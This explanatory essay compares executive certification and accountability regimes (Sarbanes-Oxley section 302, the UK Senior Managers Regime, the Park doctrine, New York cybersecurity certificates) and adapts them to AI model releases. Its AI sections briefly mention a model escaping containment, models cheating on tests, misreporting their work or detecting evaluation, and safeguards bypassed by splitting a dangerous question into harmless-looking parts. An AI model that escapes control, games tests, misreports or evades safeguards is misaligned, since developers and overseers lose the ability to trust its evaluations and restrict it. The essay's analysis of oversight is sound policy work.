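Section 404 requires companies to support the signed certification with evidence. Every annual report must include management's assessment of whether the controls over financial reporting worked at the end of the year. The outside auditor must also test the controls and report on them, but Congress exempted smaller companies and the newer ones it calls emerging growth companies from this requirement.

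If the machinery maker's chief executive wanted to report sound controls, the auditor would pick a sample of sales and ask for the signed orders. She could still lie, but she would have to fool the auditor too. Section 303 makes it unlawful for officers to mislead or pressure an auditor to distort the accounts. Other sections require the company to disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert, and require the SEC to review each listed company's disclosures at least once every three years.

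The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, fine them and bar individuals from audit work, because the profession had largely policed itself when Arthur Andersen audited Enron. It originally set the maximum fine for a person at $100,000 per violation, or $750,000 for reckless, deliberate or repeatedly negligent conduct.

### HealthSouth and the limits of a signature

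The first big test of the criminal certificate involved HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Two of them, William Owens and Weston Smith, admitted to false certification among other crimes. Owens received five years in prison and Smith received 27 months.

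Prosecutors also charged the founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with false certification. Owens had secretly recorded conversations with him, and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud without his knowledge, and in June 2005 a jury in Birmingham acquitted him on every count. His signature on the certificate did not prove that he knew about the fraud, so prosecutors depended on witnesses who were hoping for shorter sentences to show that he did.

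Scrushy did worse in civil proceedings, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2007 he agreed to pay the SEC $81 million and to stay out of the management of public companies for at least five years. In 2009 an Alabama judge ordered him to pay shareholders nearly $2.9 billion.

A later case depended on whether the certified report was false. In 2018 a jury convicted David Gibson, a former chief financial officer of the Delaware bank Wilmington Trust, of charges that included false certification. The bank had left many overdue loans out of its past-due figures because it was extending them. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the false-statement convictions. It held that the reporting rule was ambiguous and that prosecutors had not shown the bank's reading of it to be unreasonable. If the rule behind a certificate is vague, an officer may be able to defend a statement that misled its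 readers.

### Can the SEC sue over the certificate alone?

The SEC can bring civil cases under Rule 13a-14, which implements section 302. For years some judges thought filing a certificate satisfied the rule even if the certificate was false. A federal judge took that view in the SEC's case against Angelo Mozilo, the head of the mortgage lender Countrywide. Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011) reproduces the order.

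In SEC v. Jensen (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that an officer who signs a false certificate violates the SEC's certification rule. The SEC had sued the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a water-treatment company, over inflated revenue. The executives won in the trial court, but the appeals court vacated that judgment. It rejected the view that the rule requires only a signed certificate, reasoning that a certificate that didn't have to be true would be of little use to investors.

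The ruling did not lead to many cases. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, describe enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent". Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) counts fewer than two dozen SEC actions under the rule from 2020 to 2024. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone, the SEC filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds. Most of the officers it pursued under the rule ran small companies, and the certification charge was usually added to a fraud case. In more than twenty years the SEC had apparently brought one case based only on a knowingly false certificate, and none based only on a negligent one.

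Steinberg and Steinberg call the SEC's limited use of the certification rule a deliberate policy choice. The low number of cases against officers who lie has a more innocent explanation, since fraud is a graver charge that covers the same conduct. But that doesn't explain the lack of cases against careless officers, whom a fraud charge cannot reach. Steinberg and Steinberg think the rule covers negligence, and if they are right, the SEC has not used the certificate where it would add most. The rule's knowledge qualifier makes their reading open to argument, which may be one reason the SEC has not tested it.

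Criminal cases are harder to count because prosecutors tend to include false certification in larger fraud charges. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley* (2012), a law firm's blog post, has an overstated title given the HealthSouth pleas, but it reported a plausible reason for prosecutors' caution after the financial crisis. A federal prosecutor said the 2009 acquittal of two Bear Stearns hedge fund managers had made the government doubt that it could persuade juries in complex financial cases.

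In 2024 the SEC settled with the former chief executive and finance chief of Kiromic BioPharma, a small company that had not told investors that the Food and Drug Administration had put its planned drug trials on hold. The chief executive agreed to pay $125,000 and the finance chief $20,000. The company paid no fine because it had reported itself, and Posner quotes an SEC official praising the balance between holding the officers responsible and crediting the company.

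Enforcement has weakened further since then. According to NYSSCPA's *SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Actions Drop Sharply in 2025* (2026), SEC settlements in accounting cases fell from $907 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* found that the PCAOB completed 27% fewer actions than the year before, while some in Congress proposed abolishing it. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has long argued that fines on companies hurt shareholders, so the agency may turn to individuals instead.

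### Past accounts and present controls

The certificate covers what a company earned and owned over a past period, and how well its controls worked on a particular date. It is not a promise that the company will make money. The machinery maker's chief executive could truthfully certify a report in February and see her company go bankrupt in May, as long as the report had not hidden the danger.

The accounts that chief executives certify include predictions. A bank, for example, has to estimate how many of its borrowers will fail to repay. Certifying that estimate works because accounting rules limit how the bank may calculate it, auditors test the method, and within a few years everyone can compare the estimate with the actual losses. An estimate of the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid has none of these checks.

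### A version for AI safety controls

A law on AI launches could copy the six points almost line by line. Under such a law, a chief executive releasing GPT-6 Astra would have certified statements like those in the right-hand column.

| Financial certificate | Version for a model release |
|---|---|
| I have reviewed the report | I have reviewed the system card and the safety case for this version of the model |
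| To my knowledge it has no material misstatement or omission | To my knowledge no test result is wrong, and we left out none that would change the picture |
| The accounts fairly present our finances | The results fairly present what our testers found, including failures |
| I am responsible for the controls and have evaluated them | I am responsible for testing, containment, access limits and monitoring, and have evaluated them within 90 days |
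| I have told the auditors and audit committee of weaknesses and fraud | I have told the outside evaluator and the board's safety committee of serious weaknesses and any tampering with tests |
| The report describes changes in the controls | The report describes what we have changed since the evaluation |

In these lines, the executive would promise only that the public account of Astra's testing was honest and that she had checked the company's controls, not that Astra was safe.

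The fourth line would have been the hardest to sign in September 2026. In accounting, the worst kind of control failure is a "material weakness", which leaves a reasonable possibility that a serious misstatement will go undetected. The natural equivalent for AI is a weakness that could let a dangerous capability or an escape go unnoticed until it does harm. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's containment had such a weakness in July. Before releasing Astra, the chief executive would have had to state whether the company had fixed it and how she knew.

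The fifth line needs more adaptation. Section 302 singles out fraud by people with a significant role in the controls, since they can disable the checks meant to catch them. At an AI developer, a model may fill part of that role, for example by helping write the tests or reading other models' reasoning for signs of trouble. The duty to disclose should therefore cover a model that cheats on its tests or misreports what it did, as well as an employee who alters the results.

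A similar law for AI developers would also need to attach a consequence to an honest bad report. When a listed company admits that its controls are ineffective, investors can sell their shares, lenders can ask questions and the auditor will test more the next year. If an AI developer admitted the same and released the model anyway, its customers might not care, and the people at risk might not be customers. A legislature copying section 302 would have to decide who acts on such an admission and how. Perhaps it would bar release until an outside evaluator accepts the repairs.

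### What accountants have that AI testers lack

Accountants share standards that specify when a sale counts, so two competent accountants should reach similar figures for last year's sales. AI developers mostly write their own rules, in vaguer words, which could make convictions for false certification harder to sustain. In the Wilmington Trust case, banks had a written rule on overdue loans, but the convictions were still overturned because the rule was ambiguous.

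Auditors can also confirm many facts without relying on the company, for example by asking its bank for the cash balance or asking a customer whether it owes the money. Banks and customers hold no record of what an AI model can do, so outsiders have to test the model themselves.

Finally, accounting is a licensed profession with its own regulator. Independent AI evaluators exist, but no public body licenses them, inspects their work or can bar them from the field. The FRONTIER Act and Illinois's audit law both depend on finding people who can do this work, while accountancy had trained and examined its practitioners for about a century before Congress required chief executives to certify financial reports.

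Even with that help, a determined company could fool its auditors. HealthSouth's staff learned that the auditors did not examine entries below $5,000, so they split the fraud into thousands of smaller entries. AI evaluators have to worry that a developer knows which tests they will run, and that a model may detect when it is being tested.

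## How does British banking law hold managers answerable without a safety certificate?

British banking law holds senior managers responsible for the part of the business they run, without requiring them to certify that the bank is safe. Each manager signs a description of that part. If the bank breaks the rules there, the regulator can fine the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, an officer answers for what she signs about her company's accounts.

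Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis and the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that top bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

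### Who is responsible for what

A bank may not appoint a chief executive, finance chief or head of risk until a regulator has approved the candidate. The regulator judges whether the candidate is fit for the job, whereas a Qualified Person judges whether a batch of medicine is fit for sale. The FCA (2026) reported that it had decided 99.7% of applications within the three-month legal limit.

The regulators' rulebooks also list "prescribed responsibilities", such as preventing financial crime, which a firm must allocate to named senior managers. Each manager accepts her share by signing a statement of responsibilities, which also covers the rest of her job. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how it divides the work among its managers and helps the regulator find anything that nobody is in charge of.

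The signature therefore works differently from those on an American financial report. The statement describes the manager's job, so a computer failure at the bank cannot make it false. Investigators can use it after a failure to establish who was responsible for the system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) concludes from a recent case that a manager can't avoid responsibility by saying she misunderstood the document.

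The regime does include a certificate, but it is for staff. Every year, firms must check and certify that employees below senior level who could cause significant harm are fit and proper. About 139,000 people hold these roles, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

### What a regulator has to prove

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives the regulators three ways to punish a senior manager. They can show that she broke one of the conduct rules that apply to her personally, or that she was knowingly involved in a breach by her firm. The third way is the "duty of responsibility", under which the regulator must prove that:

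- the firm broke a regulatory requirement while she was a senior manager;
- she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened;
- she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

Suppose a bank fails to check thousands of new customers for links to money laundering. To hold a manager responsible, the regulator first shows that the bank broke the rules, then uses the statement of responsibilities to show that financial crime was her area. Next it has to identify what a reasonable manager would have done that she didn't, such as reading the monthly reports of a growing backlog. If she had read them, hired more staff and chased the results, she would escape punishment even though the bank had broken the rules. This is close to a negligence standard, and the regulator need only prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

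Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager. Under *Part 4 Conduct of persons working in financial services sector* of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, she would have been guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, before this rule took effect, the Treasury announced that it would be dropped. *Part 2 Financial services* of the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 instead requires the regulator to show, among other things, that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

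The Treasury was about to extend the regime to small firms and thought a reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. Some lawyers also doubted that it was compatible with human rights law. Critics saw dropping the reversed burden as a concession to the banks, while Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, called it a change of process rather than substance. He was probably right about managers who leave a full record of what they did. The change matters more when records are missing, because the gap would have counted against the manager under the original rule and can now help her.

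### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The 2013 act also created a criminal offence for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager took or agreed to a decision about how to run the business, or failed to take steps she could have taken to stop it. They must also prove that the decision caused the bank to fail, that she was aware it might, and that her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in her position. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

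The offence concerns a decision, so the manager need not have signed or said anything false. A director who backed a huge takeover after refusing to look at warnings about the target's debts might be guilty, while one who had studied the warnings and judged the risk worth taking probably would not be, even if the bank collapsed. There is no known prosecution under this provision. Banks usually fail for several reasons, and prosecutors would struggle to show that one decision caused the collapse.

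### The weekend TSB changed its computers

The closest British case to an AI launch involved Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB kept using Lloyds' computer systems after separating from Lloyds in 2014. The Spanish bank Sabadell then bought TSB and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's IT company, SABIS, was to build and operate the platform. Abarca had run SABIS before he joined TSB in October 2015. In his new job, he was responsible for supervising his former company.

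According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration, and for the bank's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules in its dealings with SABIS. TSB planned to move in November 2017, but the work ran late and the bank postponed the move to April 2018. The new plan also quickly fell behind, and in January the bank's risk team warned that moving in April would mean departing from three of the principles meant to keep the move safe.

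TSB had other warnings. It had already transferred a few services, including mobile banking and cash machines, and had problems with each. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults and that recovery had been too slow. SABIS also depended on 85 subcontractors, and it admitted that TSB might not be able to see the risks they posed.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal nothing worrying. The day before, it had asked its four most critical suppliers for written confirmations. Three had replied, and SABIS expected no difficulty with the fourth, whose reply arrived on 10 April. All but one of these assurances listed tasks or tests still to do.

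The remaining tests finished on 17 April, and Abarca signed his attestation to the board that day. TSB's executives signed identical statements that their departments were ready, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. The paragraph repeated the supplier's assurance that its work would be done in time, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board considered the move on 18 April with a 972-page memorandum. SABIS's letter was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers, so the directors depended on Abarca's paragraph.

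TSB moved its customers off the Lloyds system over the weekend of 20–22 April, after which going back was practically impossible. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The failures affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve them.

The PRA's criticism amounts to a list of questions that Abarca should have asked:

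- Had the suppliers finished the work, or did they only expect to? He never asked for an updated letter, although he had nearly two weeks to get one.
- Had SABIS examined the suppliers' confirmations critically, or just collected them?
- Did SABIS have proper testing, monitoring and control over those suppliers?
- Given the trouble with the services that had already moved, could SABIS still do the rest of the job? TSB never formally reassessed this.

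Abarca had broken a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the firm meets regulatory requirements. The PRA set his fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it did not ban him. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, according to Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023).

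The PRA faulted Abarca for vouching for a supplier on too little evidence. It did not need to show that his attestation was a lie, or even that he doubted it. American securities regulators have apparently never brought a case based solely on a careless Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, so the British approach has punished conduct that the American one has not. But the fine came five years after the failure and cost him about six weeks' pay. It is hard to say how much a fine of that size would influence an executive under pressure to meet a launch date.

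TSB also had a formal grid of assurance questions, internal auditors and consultants who produced more than 40 reports. A developer could likewise assemble a thorough safety case for a model and still base one crucial part of it on a colleague's expectation that the last tests would go well.

### How often the regulators use their powers

Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* identifies Abarca's case as the first for breaching the conduct rules written specifically for senior managers, seven years after the regime began. The regulators had already fined one senior manager, Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, under the more general conduct rules. He paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. Some of the allegations concerned Staley himself, and the regulators decided he should have kept his distance from the bank's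 handling of them.

Staley's second case concerned a 2019 letter in which Barclays falsely assured the FCA that he had not been close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The letter went out in the chairman's name, but Staley had approved it. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on him and set his fine at £1.1 million. A manager can therefore be punished for approving a misleading statement that somebody else signed.

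Three sets of cases from 2026 show the range:

| Person and firm | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Dawkins, Vector Wealth | Dishonestly fronted for a disqualified director | £269,333 and a ban |
| Kadi Kanizi, Vector Wealth | Failed to ensure that investors received proper risk warnings | £20,000 and a ban |
| Paul Taylor, Blue Horizon | Falsified documents to buy a bank, and misled people in a bid for a football club | £489,000 and a ban |
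| Esmeralda Toni, Blue Horizon | Helped to falsify documents in the bank bid | £121,200 and a ban |
| Carlos Fuenmayor, BancTrust | Failed to tell the FCA about foreign investigations and frozen accounts | £99,600, which he is contesting |

The FCA's *CEO banned for false and misleading statements* is the source for the Blue Horizon figures, and Mondaq's *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings* is the source for the account of Fuenmayor's case. His case is before a tribunal, so the FCA's findings are provisional.

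Most of these cases involve lying to people or withholding information from the regulator. Only Abarca's and Kanizi's involve an honest manager who ran part of a business badly, which is the failure the regime was mainly designed to address.

The cases described here involve seven people in ten years. There have been others, but even several times that number would be a tiny fraction of all senior managers. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports an FCA estimate of about 18,800 firms in which one person holds every senior role, and larger firms have several senior managers each. Cases might be rare because managers behave well or because regulators seldom look, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

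### What survives the reforms

In July 2025 the Treasury proposed simplifying the regime, and the government and regulators set a goal of halving the burden on firms. Small changes followed in April 2026, and in May the government introduced a bill that would remove much of the regime's detail from statute. On 22 October the regulators explained how they would use the freedom the bill would give them.

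The proposed reforms would abolish the annual certificates for staff. The Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality, and that large firms carried out thousands of assessments a year with little benefit, by their own account. A minority thought certification supported a culture of accountability below the top level. The complaints came largely from firms that bear the cost, but they are a reasonable warning that a signature required thousands of times a year can become a formality.

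Firms would also be able to appoint some senior managers, such as the head of internal audit, by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers warn unsuitable people could get through. Chief executives and heads of risk would still need approval. So would chief operations officers, because of the risks from AI and cyberattacks.

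The FCA proposes to abolish the "other overall responsibility" role, which Abarca held. According to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026), the regulators think firms have overused it as a catch-all. A bank's technology chief would probably now come under the chief operations role anyway.

The duty of responsibility would still apply, even to managers whom the regulator no longer approves in advance. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to apply the new rules in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the bill.

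### Guilty without knowing: United States v. Park

American food and drug law is harsher on managers, as the Park case shows. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. In 1971 inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park. He consulted the company's lawyers, who told him the vice president in Baltimore was dealing with it. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating food.

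To convict Park, prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not need to show that he knew about the contamination. If an officer produces evidence that he was powerless, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not.

Like Abarca, Park had relied on someone else's assurance after earlier trouble. He was fined $250, but the offence can carry up to a year in prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company linked to a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, were each sentenced to three months in prison, although prosecutors accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

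A manager who took every sensible precaution is not liable under the British duty. Under Park, precautions help only if they show that she had no power to prevent the violation, so a jury could convict someone who had been reasonably careful. This strictness is easier to defend for food, because a company can inspect a warehouse and everyone agrees that it shouldn't contain rodents. Nobody has an equally clear test for a dangerous AI model. Park would fit a specific AI violation better, such as releasing a model without a legally required test.

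### A statement of responsibilities for an AI developer

An AI developer could divide its work in the same way. The table outlines the main entries for a company releasing a model like GPT-6 Astra, with examples of steps a regulator might expect.

| Responsibility | Senior manager | Possible reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to release a model and accepting the remaining risk | Chief executive | Read the failed tests and the objections, and ask what has changed since testing |
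| Completeness and accuracy of evaluations | Head of evaluations | Confirm that the team tested the release version, and list every test it skipped |
| Containing models during training and tests | Head of security | Have staff try to break out of the test environment first, and halt similar tests after an escape |
| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | One manager for each | Commission outside attacks on the safeguards and track repairs |
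| Monitoring and incident reports after release | Head of operations | Check that warnings reach someone who can restrict the model |
| Risks that cross these boundaries | Chief risk officer | Combine the findings and report disagreements to the board |

The last entry would matter at OpenAI, which has split the assessment of catastrophic risks among several teams. The third entry would have mattered before the Hugging Face break-in. A statement of responsibilities applies from the day a manager takes the job, so it would cover tests as well as the launch.

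The TSB case suggests how a regulator might judge a launch. Suppose the head of evaluations writes on Monday that she expects the last cyber tests to finish by Thursday without surprises. The chief executive tells the board that testing supports a release, and the model goes out on Friday. To have taken reasonable steps, the chief executive would at least have needed to find out on Thursday whether the tests had finished, what they showed and whether the team had run them on the final version. The board should have seen Monday's note as well as a summary.

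The British duty also applies only if the firm has broken a rule. Banks are subject to many rules, and the PRA could cite its requirements on outsourcing. Frontier developers have far fewer binding rules, so a regulator investigating a bad launch might find that a manager was careless but the company broke no rule. A law could count a violation of the developer's own safety framework as a breach, since SB 53 already requires large developers to follow theirs. A company could then protect its managers by promising less in its framework, unless the law also set minimum contents.

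Lawmakers would also need to reconsider the burden of proof for AI, because a developer holds nearly all the evidence about how it tested a model, and a new regulator would have little experience of what a competent manager does. Requiring managers to record the steps they take, and letting the regulator draw conclusions from missing records, would be milder than the reversed burden that the Treasury abandoned.

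The most contentious part to copy would be the rule that a regulator must approve a bank's chief executive before appointment. Applied to AI companies, it would let a regulator reject a founder as chief executive, even one who controls the company's shares.

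## What do phrases such as "based on my knowledge" change?

An executive who certifies accounts, computer security or an AI model's test results vouches for work that many other people did, unlike a British senior manager, who signs a description of her own job and can check it herself. Lawyers usually limit such certifications with phrases like "based on my knowledge", and each phrase changes what would make the certification false.

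The signer's state of mind can matter both in the wording of the certificate and in the law that punishes a false one. Suppose a chief executive certifies accounts containing an error she doesn't know about. If she certified them "based on my knowledge", her statement is true. If she left the phrase out, her statement is false, but a prosecutor who has to prove a knowing lie still loses. The phrase therefore makes little difference to a perjury charge. It matters far more under a law that punishes carelessness, because a careless signer who used it has said nothing false.

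That may be why the Sarbanes-Oxley Act includes the qualifier in the section 302 certificate, which the SEC enforces in civil cases, but omits it from the criminal certificate, where prosecutors must prove knowledge anyway.

### Five common limits

If a certification includes "based on my knowledge", prosecutors need evidence such as emails, meeting notes or a witness to show that the signer knew about the error. If the phrase is left out, the error alone makes the statement false, and the remaining question is whether the law excuses the signer. The phrase also gives a nervous signer a reason to learn less, because prosecutors can use any report she reads as evidence of what she knew.

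By contrast, "after reasonable inquiry" gives the signer a reason to ask questions and keep a record of the answers. In the United States, a factory manager who applies for a major air pollution permit certifies the application on the basis of "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". If she asked nobody, that statement is false, and she can't plausibly claim she didn't know that she hadn't asked. The statement is still true if she questioned the right people and they misled her.

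Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules has used both kinds of wording. From 1938, a lawyer who signed a court filing certified that, to the best of his knowledge, there was good ground for it, and judges seldom punished anyone. In 1983 the rule-makers required the lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry first. Lawyers then accused one another of breaking the rule so often that in 1993 the rule-makers gave them 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing before an opponent could ask the judge for sanctions. The 1983 version had also made sanctions mandatory, which contributed to the accusations.

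The phrase "in all material respects" excuses small errors that would otherwise make the statement false. A prosecutor must therefore show that an error was important, though perjury and the crime of lying to a federal agency already require this. The signer needs a list of the errors to judge which ones matter, so the phrase gives her a reason to ask for one. It also gives her staff a reason to classify an awkward failure as minor.

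"Reasonable assurance" usually describes how well a system works. American securities law defines it as the degree of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A single forged order disproves a chief executive's certification that her controls prevent fraud. If she instead certifies that they give reasonable assurance against fraud, a prosecutor must show that the controls were poor, and one forgery may not be enough. She therefore has to find out how often the controls fail. California's legislators replaced this standard in SB 1047 with reasonable care, which concerns the developer's conduct.

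"In good faith" usually appears in the law as a defence. It adds little where prosecutors must already prove that the signer lied, but under strict liability it protects an honest signer. Good faith alone would also protect a signer who made no inquiries, which is why the exception in SB 53 requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith.

### When the signer prefers not to know

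A chief executive who suspects bad news might tell her staff to keep it out of her briefings, then truthfully certify that she knows of no problem. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat a person who deliberately avoided a fact as if she had known it.

In the leading case, *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), the Supreme Court held the Hong Kong company Pentalpha responsible for inducing Sunbeam to infringe a deep fryer patent owned by the French company SEB. Pentalpha had copied a fryer that SEB sold abroad, choosing a model that it knew would not carry American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied the product. He found none, and Pentalpha supplied the fryers to Sunbeam for sale in the United States.

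The court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The case was civil, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) concluded that the ruling could apply to all federal criminal cases involving knowledge. Lower courts were already using the doctrine against executives. The judge at the trial of WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers told jurors they could treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2006.

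The phrase "based on my knowledge" does not protect an executive who turns away a warning because she can guess what it contains. It does protect a busy or trusting executive, because the Supreme Court required more than recklessness or negligence. It probably also protects one who has always asked for one-page summaries and suspects nothing in particular.

Legislators can address this gap in other ways. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud on the federal government, defines knowledge to include reckless disregard of the truth. Section 302 instead requires officers to certify that they have designed controls to ensure that material information "is made known to such officers by others". An executive who has told her staff to keep bad news from her would find it hard to sign that statement honestly.

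### Three certificates side by side

New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks and insurers it regulates to file a cybersecurity certificate by 15 April each year. The department's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) sets out the current terms. The department therefore already has experience with executives' certificates, and it will also house the office that oversees frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

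The third example applies to one company, Facebook. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of breaking a 2012 order by misleading users about who could see their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) names Mark Zuckerberg as the signer for as long as he runs the company.

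The table compares both with the main claim about accounts in the U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*.

| | Accounts | New York cybersecurity | Facebook privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Chief executive and finance chief | Highest-ranking executive and security chief | Zuckerberg and the compliance officers |
| Main claim | No "untrue statement of a material fact" | The company "materially complied" last year | The privacy programme "complies in all material respects" |
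| Knowledge qualifier | "based on the officer's knowledge" | None in the rule | Only on a second claim, that the company "is not aware of any material noncompliance" |
| Basis | The officer's review and the company's controls | "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" compliance | Personal knowledge, staff certificates and summaries of reports |
| If something is wrong | Report it | File an acknowledgment of non-compliance | Correct it or tell the FTC |

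New York's wording is the strictest. A serious security failure makes the certificate false even if neither signer knew about it. Certifying without enough evidence also breaks the rule, even if the company did comply. The company must keep the evidence for five years. To convict a signer of filing a false document, though, prosecutors would have to prove that the signer knew it was false.

The acknowledgment was added in the 2023 changes. Before then, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company could not certify if it had found any non compliance that year, however minor or quickly fixed, so it had to either miss the deadline or sign something untrue. Now it can certify if the problem was not material. Otherwise, the same two officers sign an acknowledgment that lists every section the company materially broke, describes how serious each breach was, and gives a timetable for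 repairs or confirms that they are complete. The chief executive has to sign whichever document the company files, which removes one reason to lie.

Facebook's certificate is harder to interpret. Zuckerberg signs "on behalf of" the company, and the second claim is about what the company knows. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work, so a privacy engineer's discovery could make the claim false even if Zuckerberg knew nothing about it. But the order entitles him to rely "solely" on his personal knowledge, his staff's certificates and certain reports. If none of these revealed the problem, he has a strong defence.

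He also doesn't sign the quarterly certificate under penalty of perjury, although the company must swear to a notice when it changes its contact person. The form for such notices limits the sworn statement to the signer's "knowledge and reasonable belief", so a sincere belief without a reasonable basis is not enough.

### Who has paid for false cybersecurity certificates?

New York has penalised several companies over certificates that it considered false or improper:

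| Company | Year of settlement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| National Securities, a broker | 2021 | $3 million |
| First Unum and Paul Revere, insurers | 2021 | $1.8 million |
| Carnival, a cruise line licensed to sell insurance | 2022 | $5 million |
| EyeMed, a vision benefits company | 2022 | $4.5 million |
| Robinhood Crypto, a trading platform | 2022 | $30 million |

National Securities certified its compliance for 2019 although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. Each penalty also covered other failures, including weak controls against money laundering at Robinhood, so it is unknown how much of each was for the certification. The companies paid, and the settlements imposed no penalty on the officers who had signed.

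These certificates date from before the 2023 changes, when the official form still limited the claim to the best of the signer's knowledge. The department nevertheless judged them by the state of the companies' security. The companies settled, so no court tested that approach, but it suggests that a knowledge qualifier protects the signer better than the signer's company.

The federal government has used the False Claims Act in a similar way against its contractors. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules. Its former head of cybersecurity brought the case and received $2.61 million of the settlement. Rewarding insiders helps when a certification covers only what the signer knows, because the person who knows about a failure is often not the one who signs.

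### One AI claim in four strengths

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to make biological weapons. On Tuesday a tester finds that the safeguards fail if a user splits a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones. Her manager marks the problem "fix after launch" and leaves it out of the summary. The chief executive reads the summary and on Friday signs a safety certification, which could have been worded in any of four ways.

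| Statement | Is it false on Friday? | Could she be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our safeguards will stop anyone using this model to make a biological weapon." | Nobody can tell | Perhaps, after a disaster |
| "Our safeguards passed every test in our protocol." | Yes | Under strict liability, or under negligence if she should have found out |
| "After reasonable inquiry, I know of no test that our safeguards failed." | Only if her inquiry was inadequate | Yes, if it was, though under a knowledge standard only if she realised it |
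| "I believe our safeguards are adequate." | No | Almost never |

The failed test does not disprove the unqualified outcome claim, even though that claim sounds the strongest. The claim becomes false only if somebody makes a weapon, and by then it is too late for the certificate to protect anyone. An honest executive could not sign such a claim even if every test had gone well.

The process claim is false as soon as the chief executive signs it, and an inspector could prove that from the tester's log without asking what she knew. But if the law punishes only knowing lies, she is not liable, though the company may have to answer for what its tester knew. Adding "in all material respects" would lead to a dispute over whether the failure mattered. This one plainly does, but a failure that testers could reproduce only once in a thousand attempts would be harder to classify.

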